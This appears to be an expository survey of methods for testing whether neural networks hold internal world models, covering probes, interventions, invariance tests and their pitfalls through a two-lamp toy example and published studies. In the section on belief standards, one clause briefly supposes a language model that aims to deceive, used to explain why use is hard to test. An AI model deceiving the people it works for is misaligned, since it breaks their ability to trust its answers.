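# Invariance and Intervention Tests for Internal World Models in Neural Networks

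## What it means to say that a model holds a world model

A neural network's world model is an internal representation of the situation behind its data, which the network uses to compute its output. For example, a network trained only on lists of moves from a board game has a world model of the board if its internal numbers encode which piece stands on which square and its next move depends on those numbers. A network that has learned only which moves tend to follow others lacks such a model.

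The idea of a world model comes from psychology. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) traces it to Kenneth Craik and Edward Tolman. Craik proposed in 1943 that organisms carry a small-scale model of reality in their heads and try out actions on it. Tolman reported in 1948 that rats that had learned a maze took shortcuts they had never walked. Researchers disagree about whether language models have anything similar. Yann LeCun holds that models that produce text one piece at a time cannot, in principle, have world models, while others have published evidence that some of them do. The disagreement is partly about the evidence and partly about what the term means.

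Suppose a room has a left lamp and a right lamp, both off at first. Each lamp has its own switch, and pressing the switch toggles the lamp between on and off. Someone writes down the presses in order and ends the log with "lit" if at least one lamp is on or "dark" if both are off. After "left, right, left", only the right lamp is on, so the log ends with "lit". One more press of the right switch would make it "dark". An engineer trains a network on many thousands of these logs to predict the last word, and it learns to do so with almost no errors. The logs don't include the state of each lamp, and the question is whether the network keeps track of it anyway.

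### Predictions, activations, probes and interventions

A language model takes a text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. During training, a program gives the network the beginning of a passage, compares its prediction with the actual next token, and adjusts the network's weights slightly to make that token more probable next time. The weights stay fixed after training. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, by Goldstein and Levinstein, distinguishes them from the activations, the temporary numbers the network computes while processing a particular input. If the network represents the current state of the lamps, it must do so in the activations, because the weights are the same for every log and so can't track a state that changes between logs.

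Most language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and then a small neural network processes each vector separately. Each token position has a running vector, called the residual stream, to which every layer adds its result. After "left, right, left", the vector at the last position initially contains no information about the two earlier presses. The model computes the next token from the final vector at that position alone, so any information it needs about the earlier presses has to get there through attention.

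A network's training objective does not fully describe what the network does to meet it. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, use the term "redescription fallacy" for the inference that a network trained to predict tokens does nothing else. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, make the same point with evolution, which favoured reproductive success but still produced humans who track the truth in some domains. These arguments leave open whether a given network holds a world model. A network could predict "lit" and "dark" well by tracking the lamps or by memorising enough logs.

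To look for the lamps' states in the network's activations, researchers train a probe, a small separate model whose only input is those activations. They run a few thousand logs through the network, save one layer's activation vector at the last press of each log, and label each vector with the true state of the right lamp. They then fit a linear probe, with one weight for each number in the vector, so that the weighted sum plus a constant is positive when the lamp is on and negative when it is off. If the probe also does well on logs not used for fitting, the state of the right lamp is decodable.

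An intervention changes the activations in the middle of a run. The experimenter can push the vector along the probe's weights until the sum changes sign and the probe gives "right lamp off", then let the remaining layers run. After "left, right, left", this edit should switch the network's answer from "lit" to "dark", because the right lamp was the only one on. After "left, right", the same edit should leave the answer at "lit", because the left lamp is still on. Testing both predictions is useful because an edit that merely damaged the network might well flip the first answer but would be unlikely to leave the second unchanged.

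### State, simulator and behaviour

People use "world model" to mean at least three things. One is a representation of the current state, for example something inside the network that matches which lamps are on.

A world model can also be a simulator of what actions do. This is the usual sense in reinforcement learning, where a program learns to act from rewards. *From Tokens to States* (2026) gives the standard formalism: a set of states S, a set of actions A, a transition function T that takes a state and an action and returns probabilities for the next state, and a distribution ρ₀ over starting states. An agent plans by applying T repeatedly to imagined actions before it takes a real one. A simulator of the room could predict the result of pressing the left switch twice and the right switch once before anybody touched either.

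People also use "world model" to describe behaviour that fits the world, regardless of how the model produces it. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses the term in this sense and proposes measures of how well a generative model has recovered the rules of a domain.

The simulator formalism is easy to satisfy unless someone specifies which world it is about. *From Tokens to States* treats the state as the text so far, the action as the next token, and the transition as appending that token to the text. Every language model that generates text token by token then fits the definition. This is formally correct, but the "world" is now the log itself and no longer includes the lamps.

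Experiments on board games, maps and described rooms mostly test for a representation of state, which is what "world model" means below. Millière and Buckner similarly define a world model as a representation of the entities, relations or processes in a system's environment that preserves their structure and on which the system's behaviour depends. They add that cognitive scientists often also require the model to be able to run "offline" to simulate possible futures and evaluate counterfactuals. A network could represent both lamps correctly after every press without being able to do this.

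### The definition of Li, Viégas and Wattenberg

In *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) give the most exact version of the state sense. They had seen heated conversations in which it was unclear what people were arguing about. They take the activations at some layer of the network and ask how these relate to the world that produced the data.

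| Symbol | Meaning | In the two-lamp room |
|---|---|---|
| W | the world | the evening in the room, with its lamps, switches and presses |
| α, from W to X | the observation function | keeping the log |
| X | the data that the network receives | the log of presses |
| f₁, from X to Z | the layers before the cut | the layers that process the log |
| Z | the activations at the cut | the vectors after a chosen layer |
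| f₂, from Z to Y | the layers after the cut | the layers that produce the answer |
| Y | the output | the probabilities of "lit" and "dark" |
| M | the model space | two numbers, one per lamp, 0 for off and 1 for on |
| φ₁, from W to M | the map from world to model | looking at the lamps |
| g, from Z to M | the map from activations to model | the probe |

There are two routes from W to M, and the definition requires them to agree: g(f₁(α(w))) = φ₁(w) for every w in W. Suppose the presses were left, right, left. Someone who looks at the lamps afterward sees left off and right on, so φ₁ gives (0, 1). On the other route, the log-keeper writes down the presses, the early layers turn the log into activations, and the probe turns the activations into two numbers. If these are also (0, 1), and the routes agree for all other evenings too, then Z contains a world model M. Real networks never satisfy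 such equations exactly, so Li and colleagues accept good approximations. They add that a network with an approximate fit may combine a world model with rules of thumb.

The researcher has to choose both g and φ₁ from classes of simple functions fixed in advance. Otherwise the definition is empty, because one could pick any g, define φ₁ as whatever g produces, and the equation would hold. Also, if the activations merely stored the log, a sufficiently complex probe g could count the presses by itself, and its success would be little evidence about the network. Researchers usually choose a linear map for g. Because the domain of φ₁ is as messy as a real room, Li and colleagues settle for functions that a person can understand and describe, and they admit that this class is vague.

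Their remaining conditions deal with cases in which the equation holds for an uninteresting reason.

A world model is *learned* if no equally simple function gets from the data X to M directly. This excludes data that already contain the model. If the log-keeper had written the state of both lamps after each press, a probe on the final entry of the raw log would recover them, and we would learn nothing new about the network by finding them in its activations. The actual logs meet the condition because a lamp is on when the number of its presses is odd, which a weighted sum cannot capture even for two presses. The left lamp is off after "left, left" and "right, right", but on after "left, right" and "right, left". Each press contributes a fixed amount to the sum, so the two mixed logs have the same combined total as the two unmixed ones. If both mixed logs exceed a threshold, at least one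 unmixed log must exceed it too, so no threshold separates "on" from "off".

This condition is easy to underestimate. Li and colleagues point out that word co-occurrence counts already contain rough linear models of things such as gender or the relation of countries to capitals. Their other example is a theorem by the mathematician Floris Takens about a system with n dimensions that changes step by step and is measured by a single number at each step. Under mild conditions, windows of 2n + 1 successive readings contain a smoothly distorted copy of the whole system. A network trained on the readings might then appear to have reconstructed hidden dynamics that were already in its input.

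A world model is *emergent* if no simple function gets from the output Y back to M. Here the trivial case is a task that forces the representation. If the network had to write "left off, right on" at the end of each log, its late layers would obviously encode both lamps. The word "lit" fits three different lamp states, so the task as it stands does not ask for them. (Other writers use "emergent" for abilities that appear suddenly during training, which is a separate matter.)

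A world model is *causal* if the output depends on it. Formally, there is an aspect A of the output, a function h that extracts A from Y, and a function φ₂ from M to A such that h(f₂(z)) = φ₂(g(z)). A must also vary, since a constant would satisfy the equation trivially. In the lamp case, h picks the likelier word and φ₂ gives "lit" if either lamp is on. The condition excludes information that the network encodes but doesn't use. Li and colleagues give the example of activations in two blocks, Z₁ and Z₂, where Z₁ contains a world model but the later layers read only Z₂. They also note that it makes sense to test the equation on activations that real inputs don't produce, and the lamp case requires this. On ordinary logs, any network that answers correctly gives "lit" exactly when a lamp is on, even if it ignores Z₁. Distinguishing such a network from one that uses Z₁ requires an edited activation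 vector whose encoded lamp states don't match the log.

A causal model is *causally complete* if M determines the whole output, not just some aspect of it. Suppose the network gives "lit" a probability of 99 per cent after short logs and 80 per cent after long ones. The lamp states still determine which word is more likely, but something related to log length also affects the probabilities, so the lamp states only partly explain the output. Li and colleagues give a real example of an incomplete model, a single neuron that Radford and colleagues found in 2017 in a network trained to predict the next character of Amazon reviews. The neuron's value tracked the reviewer's sentiment. The network wrote negative continuations when the researchers fixed the value at zero and positive ones when they fixed it at one, but the neuron alone could not determine the next character.

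Finally, a world model is *local* if all this holds only for some part W′ of the world. A general language model might track lamps in logs like these but not in novels. Calling the world model local makes clear that a result from one narrow domain may not apply to the whole network. Li and colleagues speculate that local models are the most anyone can hope to find in general-purpose systems.

### What philosophers ask of a representation

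Philosophers have studied the related question of what makes an internal state a representation of something and not merely an effect of it. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, proposes three criteria for representation in language models and turns each into an experiment.

Her first is information, which the activations carry if someone can train a successful probe on them. Information theory provides a reason to treat a probe's score this way. If R is the state of the right lamp and Z is the activations, the information that Z carries about R is I(R; Z) = H(R) − H(R | Z), the uncertainty about the lamp minus the uncertainty that remains given the activations. A probe's average prediction error, measured as cross-entropy, cannot be lower than the remaining uncertainty. If the lamp is on in half of the logs, H(R) is one bit, so a probe with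 an error of 0.1 bits guarantees that Z carries at least 0.9 bits of information about R.

Her second criterion, use, requires that the output get worse when an intervention reduces the information about the lamp and leaves everything else roughly as it was. Other information must stay roughly intact because one vector can carry many properties at once. An edit aimed at the information about the right-hand lamp that also scrambled the information about the left-hand one would spoil the answer without showing that the network used the information about the right-hand lamp.

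Harding's third criterion is that misrepresentation must be possible. Suppose the network answers "dark" after a log that leaves the right lamp on. A probe may show that the activations represent the right lamp as off. If editing the activations to represent it as on changes the answer to "lit", the misrepresented lamp state caused the error. Harding's example is a language model that rejects "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, perhaps because it represents "waltzes" as a verb. The same kind of edit could test this guess.

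A test for representation has to ask whether a state can be in error, because information alone does not separate correct states from mistaken ones. *Use and usability* (2026) gives the example of a person who puts on prism glasses and reaches to the left for an object on the right. The person's internal state depends on what is in view as closely as anyone else's, so it carries as much information, and that information alone gives no ground for saying that the person has the object in the wrong place. Likewise, if "right lamp on" is just a name for whatever activations in the network tend to accompany a lit right lamp, nothing could count as a mistake. Millière and Buckner report that the common remedy is to appeal to function. On this view, a state represents what evolution or training selected it to track, and it misrepresents when something else sets it off.

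*Representation in large language models* (2025) leaves misrepresentation out of its criteria for diagnosing representation, arguing that representation and misrepresentation alone do not explain anything about a system's successes and failures. Herrmann and Levinstein consider the criterion redundant for their purposes, because a model that represents truth can always assign a claim the wrong truth value. The definition may well not need this criterion, but it is still useful as an experiment, because correcting an error tests the lamp representation on the logs where the network fails. A study that only damages correct answers does not test the representation on those logs.

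Herrmann and Levinstein focus on belief, meaning an internal marking of sentences as true or false. They set four standards, which a network can meet to different degrees. *Accuracy* requires the probe's readings to be mostly true on questions the model ought to get right. *Coherence* requires the readings to be logically consistent and to stay the same when a sentence is reworded, as when "the cup is to the right of the dog" becomes "the dog is to the left of the cup". *Uniformity* requires one decoding method to work across subjects, so that a probe fitted on the locations of cities also works on the sizes of numbers. *Use* is close to Harding's standard, but it is harder to test for belief because a model that aims to deceive also does better with true beliefs.

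They argue that accuracy alone is too weak. In any set of clear and settled facts, the true statements are also easy to verify online, so a probe that sorts them accurately may have found "true and easy to verify online" rather than "true". Coherence alone is also too weak, because a marking for "most Westerners believe this" could be about as consistent as a marking for truth.

### Three tests and the rival explanations they exclude

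For a claim about state, these standards reduce to three tests, all of which assume that a probe can decode the state. This assumption corresponds to Harding's information criterion, Herrmann and Levinstein's accuracy criterion, and Li and colleagues' basic equation.

The invariance test keeps the state fixed and changes the wording, language or notation. It corresponds to the part of the philosophers' coherence standard that concerns rewording. For the room, one would compare "left, right, left" with "Mara pressed the left switch, then the right one, then the left one again". The rival explanation is that the activations follow features of the words, such as how often "left" occurred or which switch came last, that happened to correlate with the lamps in the original logs. In the notation of Li and colleagues, a new wording is a new observation function α′, and a network passes the test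 if the same g still gives φ₁(w). Their definition holds α fixed, so a network can satisfy it in one notation without passing this test.

The intervention test edits the model's internal state and checks whether the output changes as the edited state would predict. It corresponds to the criterion of use in both philosophical lists and to the causal condition in Li and colleagues' definition. The test is meant to rule out the possibility that the model contains the information but doesn't use it.

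Probe transfer tests for uniformity by applying a probe fitted on one kind of input, unchanged, to another kind, where both the wording and the states may differ. For example, one could fit the lamp probe on terse logs and then run it on short stories about people coming home. If it scores well on the stories, it is unlikely to have found a property that correlates with the lamps' states only in terse logs. A low score is harder to interpret, because the network may represent lamps differently in stories, or it may use one representation throughout and the probe may have relied on an incidental feature of the logs.

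Four networks that all predict "lit" and "dark" well illustrate what the tests distinguish. The first is a lookup table with one internal unit for each stored log, and the unit that matches the input gives the answer. Li and colleagues use a similar case, a program that predicts every next board in tic-tac-toe from a table of move sequences, to explain why they do not count perfect behaviour as a world model. The second network represents the lamp states in one block of its activations but gets its answers from another block, which contains memorised logs. The third computes its answers from the lamp states in the same way for every kind of text. The fourth also computes its answers from the lamp states, but it represents those states differently in terse logs and in stories.

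| Network | Invariance: same presses, reworded as a story | Intervention: turn one lamp off inside | Probe transfer: from terse logs to stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup table | fails, since each wording has its own unit or none | fails, since it has no lamp to turn off | fails |
| Idle lamp states | can pass | fails, since the answer stays the same | can pass |
| Shared lamp states, in use | passes | passes | passes |
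| Separate lamp states, in use | fails | passes within each kind of text | fails |

The lookup table fails before the tests begin, because a probe on its units can memorise the logs it was fitted on but has no useful weight for the unit that a new log activates. An experimenter could still switch off one log's unit and switch on another's, and the answer would change to match the second log. But this replaces the entire log, so it cannot turn off the right lamp while leaving the left one alone. An intervention therefore has to target the property in question, and copying over all the activations from another input is weak evidence of a world model.

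The network with idle lamp states can do well on both tests that only read activations, so no amount of probing can replace an intervention. By Li and colleagues' definition, the last network has a causal world model in each kind of text, and "local" describes its limits. By Herrmann and Levinstein's standards, it falls short on uniformity. They call that requirement pragmatic and say that a model that tracked truth piecemeal would have beliefs in some sense, but no single belief-like representation. Both sides can describe the network correctly, so they disagree less than it seems. A failed transfer limits where a claim applies, while a failed intervention, if the edit was a good one, removes the basis for claiming that the network uses the representation at all.

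### World models and understanding

Passing all three tests would not show that a network understands lamps. Gupta and Pruthi (2026) argue in *Beyond World Models* that world models fall short of human-level understanding, even if they include the rules by which states change as well as the states themselves. Their argument applies even more strongly to a representation of state alone.

Gupta and Pruthi's main case is Douglas Hofstadter's thought experiment about a computer built from dominoes. To test whether a number is prime, an operator lays out that many dominoes in an input stretch and tips the first one. With 641 dominoes, a certain domino further along never falls. Using a world model that tracks each domino, one can explain this by noting that its neighbours never fell either, and trace that back through the whole network. But the explanation that makes sense of the pattern is that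 641 is prime, and the positions of the dominoes do not include primality. Gupta and Pruthi find similar gaps in mathematics and physics. One can check every step of a proof without seeing why the steps come in that order, and one can picture Niels Bohr's electrons jumping between orbits without knowing that Bohr introduced the jumps to explain why atoms emit light only at certain frequencies. They argue that having a world model is not the same as understanding, but they do not claim that AI models cannot understand.

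An obvious reply is to add primality to the world model as another state. Gupta and Pruthi answer that this makes the idea irrefutable, since a defender could respond to any failure by adding a richer state. Their objection is fair against world models as a general theory of understanding. It applies less to a particular experiment, where the researcher has to name the property first and can then find that no probe decodes it, or that editing it changes nothing.

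## What probes and interventions can and cannot show

When a probe decodes nothing or an edit changes nothing, the tool may be at fault. Successful results can also mislead, because a probe is itself a trained model and may learn a property from its own labels, while an edit may change an answer through a route the network never normally uses. Several groups have therefore run experiments on the tools. Most of these experiments use grammatical properties such as parts of speech, because large collections of text already have grammatical labels, but the same problems arise with lamps and game boards.

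### Random labels and the strength of the probe

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how well a probe can do on labels that have no meaning. They worked with ELMo, an early language model that gives each word a vector reflecting the sentence around it, and trained probes to assign one of 45 parts of speech to each word. They then made a control task from the same words. For each word in the vocabulary they drew one tag at random, and they gave that tag to every occurrence of the word, whatever its role in the sentence. "Love" might count as an adverb everywhere and "run" as a preposition. The tags follow no rule, so a probe can learn them only by recognising the word behind each vector and memorising its tag. The difference between the two scores is the probe's selectivity:

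selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A linear probe scored 97.2 per cent on real parts of speech and 71.2 per cent on random ones. The difference, called selectivity, was 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3 per cent on real parts of speech, but it did almost as well on random ones, at 92.8 per cent, so its selectivity was only 4.5 points. Dropout, the usual way to restrain such probes, did not improve selectivity. Shrinking the hidden layer to ten units lowered the score on random parts of speech to 80.6 per cent, with 97.2 per cent on real ones.

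Selectivity can also change a conclusion about the network. Probes on ELMo's first layer identified parts of speech slightly more accurately than probes on its second (97.2 against 96.6 per cent), but linear probes on the second layer were more selective (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer, which makes it easier for a probe to memorise. A high control score shows that a probe had the capacity to solve the real task by memorising, but does not prove that it did so.

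Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, reject the preference for weak probes. Like Harding, they use a probe's cross-entropy to bound the information that a vector R carries about a tag T. For a probe q, the cross-entropy is

H_q(T | R) = H(T | R) + average KL(p ‖ q)

where p is the true distribution of tags given the vector, and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the probe's probabilities are from the true ones. A better probe has a smaller divergence and so gives a tighter bound. On this view one should always use the best probe available, however large. Pimentel and colleagues also ask why anyone should penalise memorisation, since learning words is part of learning a language.

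If no two sentences produce the same vectors, which is almost certain when vectors consist of real numbers, one could in principle recover a sentence from its vectors. The vectors then carry exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence does, so we would learn about English from a perfect probe but nothing about the network.

Researchers, then, want to know whether the information is easy to extract. Pimentel and colleagues accept this but call for others to define ease of extraction. Their concession leaves a good reason to restrict probes, since a restriction specifies the form in which a network must hold the information for it to count. Li and colleagues rely on this reason when they fix a class of simple maps in advance. Pimentel and colleagues do want baselines, and theirs replaces each vector with a static word embedding. BERT, a language model that fills gaps in sentences,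 carried more information about parts of speech than that baseline in only five of eleven languages.

Other papers have criticised or replaced the control task. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a probe that scored 74.48 per cent on random tags even though it had ranked as highly selective in other tests. The paper questions the assumption that random labels are unrelated to the vectors. A vector usually reveals its word, and the word determines the random tag. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) replaces accuracy with the number of bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who has the vectors. This number increases with the probe's complexity as well as its errors, and using it avoids the need to tune a probe for selectivity.

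*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, still presents selectivity as a baseline for probes and treats a high value as a sign that the representation encodes the property. This overstates the evidence, because random word labels rule out only one shortcut.

*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether an activation vector from a model's written-out reasoning will succeed when copied into another run. Vectors from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well by recognising position alone. To test for this, one control shuffles the true labels among vectors from the same position. The real probes beat this control by an average of 0.284 in AUC for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B, so they must have used information besides position.

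### Properties that a network encodes without needing them

Even when the information comes from the network, the network may not need it for its task. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy, 2020) tested this with networks trained to decide whether one sentence implied a second, contradicted it or left it open. Some networks learned only from pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, so tense could not help with the decision. Others learned from a sample of the same size that included all tenses.

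The researchers then probed both kinds of network for whether a sentence was in the past or present tense. For one recurrent network, an older design than the transformer, the probe scored 82.79 per cent when tense had been useless in training and 82.93 per cent when it had been useful, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The results were similar for whether the subject or object of a sentence was singular or plural.

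Much of this information came from the pretrained word vectors that the networks started with. With random starting vectors, the two scores fell to 63.07 and 63.75 per cent. Both were still above chance, and probing still worked about as well on the network that didn't need tense as on the other. In another experiment, the task was to decide whether two strings began with the same letter, a or b. Ravichander and colleagues inserted the letter c as noise at a random place in half of the strings. A probe could still detect from the network's activations whether a string contained c, with accuracy well above chance, though less accurately in networks with fewer units.

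These networks are small and old by current standards, but one clear case of a probe finding a property that the task never required is enough to show that a probe's success can't establish that a network uses that property. Ravichander and colleagues add that a probe's failure can be more informative, since a network has difficulty using information that no one can find in it.

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) measure how much a network uses a property by erasing it. They train a linear probe for the property, remove the directions the probe uses from every activation vector, and train a new probe on what is left. They repeat this until no linear probe does better than guessing the most common label. They then put the altered vectors back into the network, where any loss in performance should indicate how much the network relied on the property. Because removing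 directions is itself damaging, they also remove the same number of random directions for comparison.

They applied the method to BERT's final layer. All figures below are percentages.

| Property | Guessing the commonest label | Linear probe | Word prediction, intact | After random erasure | After erasing the property |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation between words | 11.4 | 76.0 | 94.1 | 12.3 | 7.1 |
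| Part of speech, fine-grained | 13.2 | 89.5 | 94.1 | 56.5 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, coarse | 31.8 | 92.3 | 94.1 | 89.7 | 61.9 |
| Type of named entity | 86.1 | 93.5 | 94.0 | 92.6 | 83.1 |
| Start of a phrase | 59.3 | 85.1 | 94.0 | 93.8 | 94.2 |
| End of a phrase | 58.5 | 83.1 | 94.0 | 93.9 | 94.3 |

Elazar and colleagues found no correlation between how well a probe decoded a property and how much its removal mattered (p = 0.871), but with only six properties, this is weak evidence about the general relationship. The contrast between individual properties is more convincing. A probe detects the start of a phrase far more accurately than chance, yet erasing that information does not reduce the model's accuracy, while erasing coarse parts of speech reduces it by 32 points. The result for grammatical relations is not very informative because the method removed 738 of the vectors' 768 dimensions,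 and removing random ones was nearly as destructive.

The 94 per cent accuracy comes from a setting in which BERT can see the word it is supposed to predict. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word, as in BERT's training, accuracy began at 57.7 per cent. Erasing the starts of phrases lowered it to 56.9 per cent and erasing the ends lowered it to 56.2, slightly more than random erasure did. So BERT may make some use of phrase boundaries, although much less than their decodability would suggest. An earlier layer may also have used them already, as Elazar and colleagues note, because their result covers only what the network does after the layer where they intervened.

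### Changing the meaning of program instructions

When a probe predicts a changing state, such as a robot's position, the activations might contain only a list of past actions, from which the probe has learned to calculate the state. Random labels do not solve this problem. Jin and Rinard (2023), in *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, designed an experiment to separate what the network computed from what the probe learned.

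A transformer with 350 million parameters was trained on 500,000 programs for Karel, a robot on an 8-by-8 grid. Each program has six to ten instructions, such as "move" and "turnRight". In the training text, each program follows five examples of the grid before and after the program runs, but the text never shows the grids in between. By the end of training, the model wrote a correct program for 92.4 per cent of new examples.

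While the model generated programs, Jin and Rinard probed its activations for the robot's position, its direction and whether an obstacle was in front of it. The combined accuracy was 63.2 per cent for a linear probe and 82.3 per cent for a probe with two hidden layers. Over the second half of training, the linear probe's accuracy rose with the share of correct programs (R² = 0.904). This is consistent with the model having learned to track the robot. But the larger probe was much more accurate than the linear one, as one would also expect if the probe, rather than the model, were executing the program.

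To test this, Jin and Rinard kept the model the same and changed what the instructions meant. Suppose "move" now turns the robot to the right and "turnRight" moves it forward. The same program then produces a different series of positions, and they trained a new probe to predict these from the same activations. If the activations held only a list of instructions, a probe should learn the new meanings about as easily as the old ones. The new probes were less accurate, so the activations must contain something that makes the real meanings easier to learn.

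The inference requires that the new meanings be no harder to learn in themselves. Jin and Rinard (2024), in *Latent Causal Probing*, worked out an exact condition. Call the real meanings M and the alternative M′, and let acc(A, B) be the accuracy when the language model learns from programs with meanings A and the probe learns meanings B. We would like to know acc(M, M) − acc(M′, M), the accuracy that is due to the language model having learned from M. That would require training a second language model. The experiment measures acc(M, M) − acc(M, M′) instead, which requires only a second probe. The replacement is safe if

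acc(M′, M′) ≥ acc(M, M) and acc(M, M′) ≥ acc(M′, M).

The second inequality means that the measured difference is no larger than the one we want, so if the measured difference is positive, the one we want is positive too. The first inequality gives the same result with M and M′ swapped.

Both conditions involve a language model trained on M′, so a researcher has to either argue that they hold or train that model after all. The argument is easy if M′ swaps two instructions and the training programs are random. Exchanging the two instructions' names then turns either language into the other, so both inequalities hold as equalities. The argument is much harder for English, because nobody can say what the training text would have looked like if "dog" had been an adjective.

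Jin and Rinard's experiment provides good evidence that the probe wasn't computing the robot's position entirely by itself. It does not test whether the model uses that position when it generates the next instruction, because they intervened on the labels and not on the activations.

### How complete and how selective an edit is

Testing whether a model uses a piece of information requires editing its activations. In *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024) checked whether common editing methods do what researchers intend. They gave BERT sentences with the verb missing, such as "the boy with the keys … the door", and tried to change the subject from singular to plural in BERT's activations. The edit should make BERT prefer "open" to "opens" without changing how it represents the number of the other noun, "keys".

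To see what an edit had done, they used validation probes, which they trained on separate sentences in which the numbers of the two nouns were independent. These probes had no part in designing the edits. Let P̂ be the probabilities that the validation probe gives for the subject's number after the edit, and P* the probabilities that a perfect edit would produce. Completeness is then

C = 1 − δ(P̂, P*)

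where δ is the total variation distance, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that have nothing in common. If the edit should make the subject plural and the probe puts the chance of a plural at 90 per cent, completeness is 0.9. If the edit should erase number altogether, P* is an even split, and Canby and colleagues rescale the distance so that the score still runs from 0 to 1.

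Selectivity, which has nothing to do with Hewitt and Liang's measure of the same name, is one minus the rescaled change in the reading for "keys". An edit that does nothing is perfectly selective, so they combine the two scores into a harmonic mean, 2CS/(C + S), which they call reliability. These are the results for BERT's final layer, with each method at its most reliable setting:

| Method | What it does | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
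|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep | moves the vector to the plural side of several linear probes | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM | changes the vector until a nonlinear probe reads "plural" | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| INLP | erases the directions that linear probes use | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE | erases a small linear subspace | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

No method did well in every layer. FGSM and two similar nonlinear methods were the most reliable in layers 1 to 9, and AlterRep was the most reliable in layers 10 to 12. With every method, strengthening the edit eventually damaged the model's encoding of the other noun's number. According to *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024), such damage makes a change in the output hard to interpret.

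Amnesic probing uses INLP, so INLP's low completeness affects how to interpret Elazar and colleagues' results. If part of a property remains after erasure, an unchanged output does not show that the network ignores that property. The same problem arises when researchers can decode a game board from a network but cannot edit it. Canby and colleagues blame the goal of erasure and don't conclude that researchers should give up on editing, because AlterRep uses the same linear probes as INLP and scores far better.

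Their explanation is that the subject of an English sentence always has a number. An erased vector therefore corresponds to no input that BERT could receive, whereas a vector edited from singular to plural has a natural counterpart in the sentence with "boys". This is a good reason to replace a state with another possible state, when one can, rather than erase it. But it also limits their measurements, because the validation probes had not been trained on erased vectors. An odd reading on such a vector may be the probe's error, which could account for some of the gap between erasing and replacing.

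They also answer critics who had found that erased information was recoverable. Those critics tested only linear erasure, and showed that a network could learn to use the remaining information after further training. This is different from showing whether the existing network uses it. On that question, it is encouraging that more reliable edits generally had larger effects on BERT's choice of verb.

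### Edits that open an unused pathway

An edit can score well on these measures and still mislead us about how the network works. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) demonstrated this in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* for activation patching, in which an experimenter runs a network on one input and inserts activations from a run on another. If the experimenter copies the right activations from "The Eiffel Tower is in" into a run on "The Colosseum is in", the network answers "Paris". This suggests that those activations matter for recalling a landmark's location.

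Copying everything in a component is crude, so researchers often copy only the part that lies along one direction v, a vector of length 1. If a is the activation vector from the first input and b the one from the second, the patched vector is

b′ = b + (v·a − v·b)v.

The rest of b stays as it was. Makelov and colleagues found that the output can change even when v is not the direction in which the network stores the property.

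Return to the room with two lamps, and suppose that some layer has two numbers related to the right lamp. The first is 1 when the lamp is on and −1 when it is off, but no later layer reads it. Later layers do read the second number and would answer "lit" if it rose to 1, but it is 0 for every log. The network actually keeps track of the lamp somewhere else. Now patch from a log where the right lamp is on, a = (1, 0), into one where both lamps are off, b = (−1, 0), along the diagonal v = (1, 1)/√2. The projections are 1/√2 and −1/√2, so their difference is √2, and

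b′ = (−1, 0) + √2 · (1, 1)/√2 = (0, 1).

The second number has risen from 0 to 1, and the network outputs "lit". A probe along v also decodes the lamp's state perfectly, because of the first number. So v passes both the decoding and editing tests, although the network normally uses neither number to track the lamp. Makelov and colleagues call the first component causally disconnected and the second dormant. No log produces the vector (0, 1).

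The effect occurs in language models as well as in theory. In one task, the model reads a sentence in which one person gives something to another, and it has to name the recipient. A search for a direction that changes the answer found one in a layer that, according to earlier work, contributes almost nothing to this task. The effect also occurs in edits to stored facts, which would explain why others had succeeded in changing a fact by editing layers where the model did not seem to store it.

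Makelov and colleagues find it implausible that the two components are a real part of the computation whose effects normally cancel out, because their analysis predicts such directions in practically every hidden MLP layer between two communicating parts of a transformer. These layers have more hidden units than outputs, so many directions in them have no effect on the output and can serve as the disconnected component.

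They do not reject patching. In the same naming task, they found another direction that does carry the information, and they confirmed this with separate experiments on the mechanism. They advise preferring the residual stream, where they think the illusion is less likely, and looking for evidence beyond the change in the output.

*Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) defends its patching experiments along these lines. The experiments patch the residual stream, and the researchers also examined what the subspaces responded to. They chose subspaces that carry as little information about each other as possible, without considering the effect of patching. This helps in cases like the lamp example, where the value along the diagonal v always determines the value along the perpendicular diagonal on real logs, since both depend on the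 unread number. A method that looks for independent subspaces would not separate the two diagonals. This makes the illusion unlikely, although independence alone doesn't show that the network uses a subspace.

### Causally identified features on unfamiliar inputs

Finding features by intervention takes more work than probing, so it is reasonable to expect a practical benefit, such as predicting a model's errors. In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) asked whether features that cause a model's answers on familiar inputs can also be used to predict whether its answers on unfamiliar inputs are correct.

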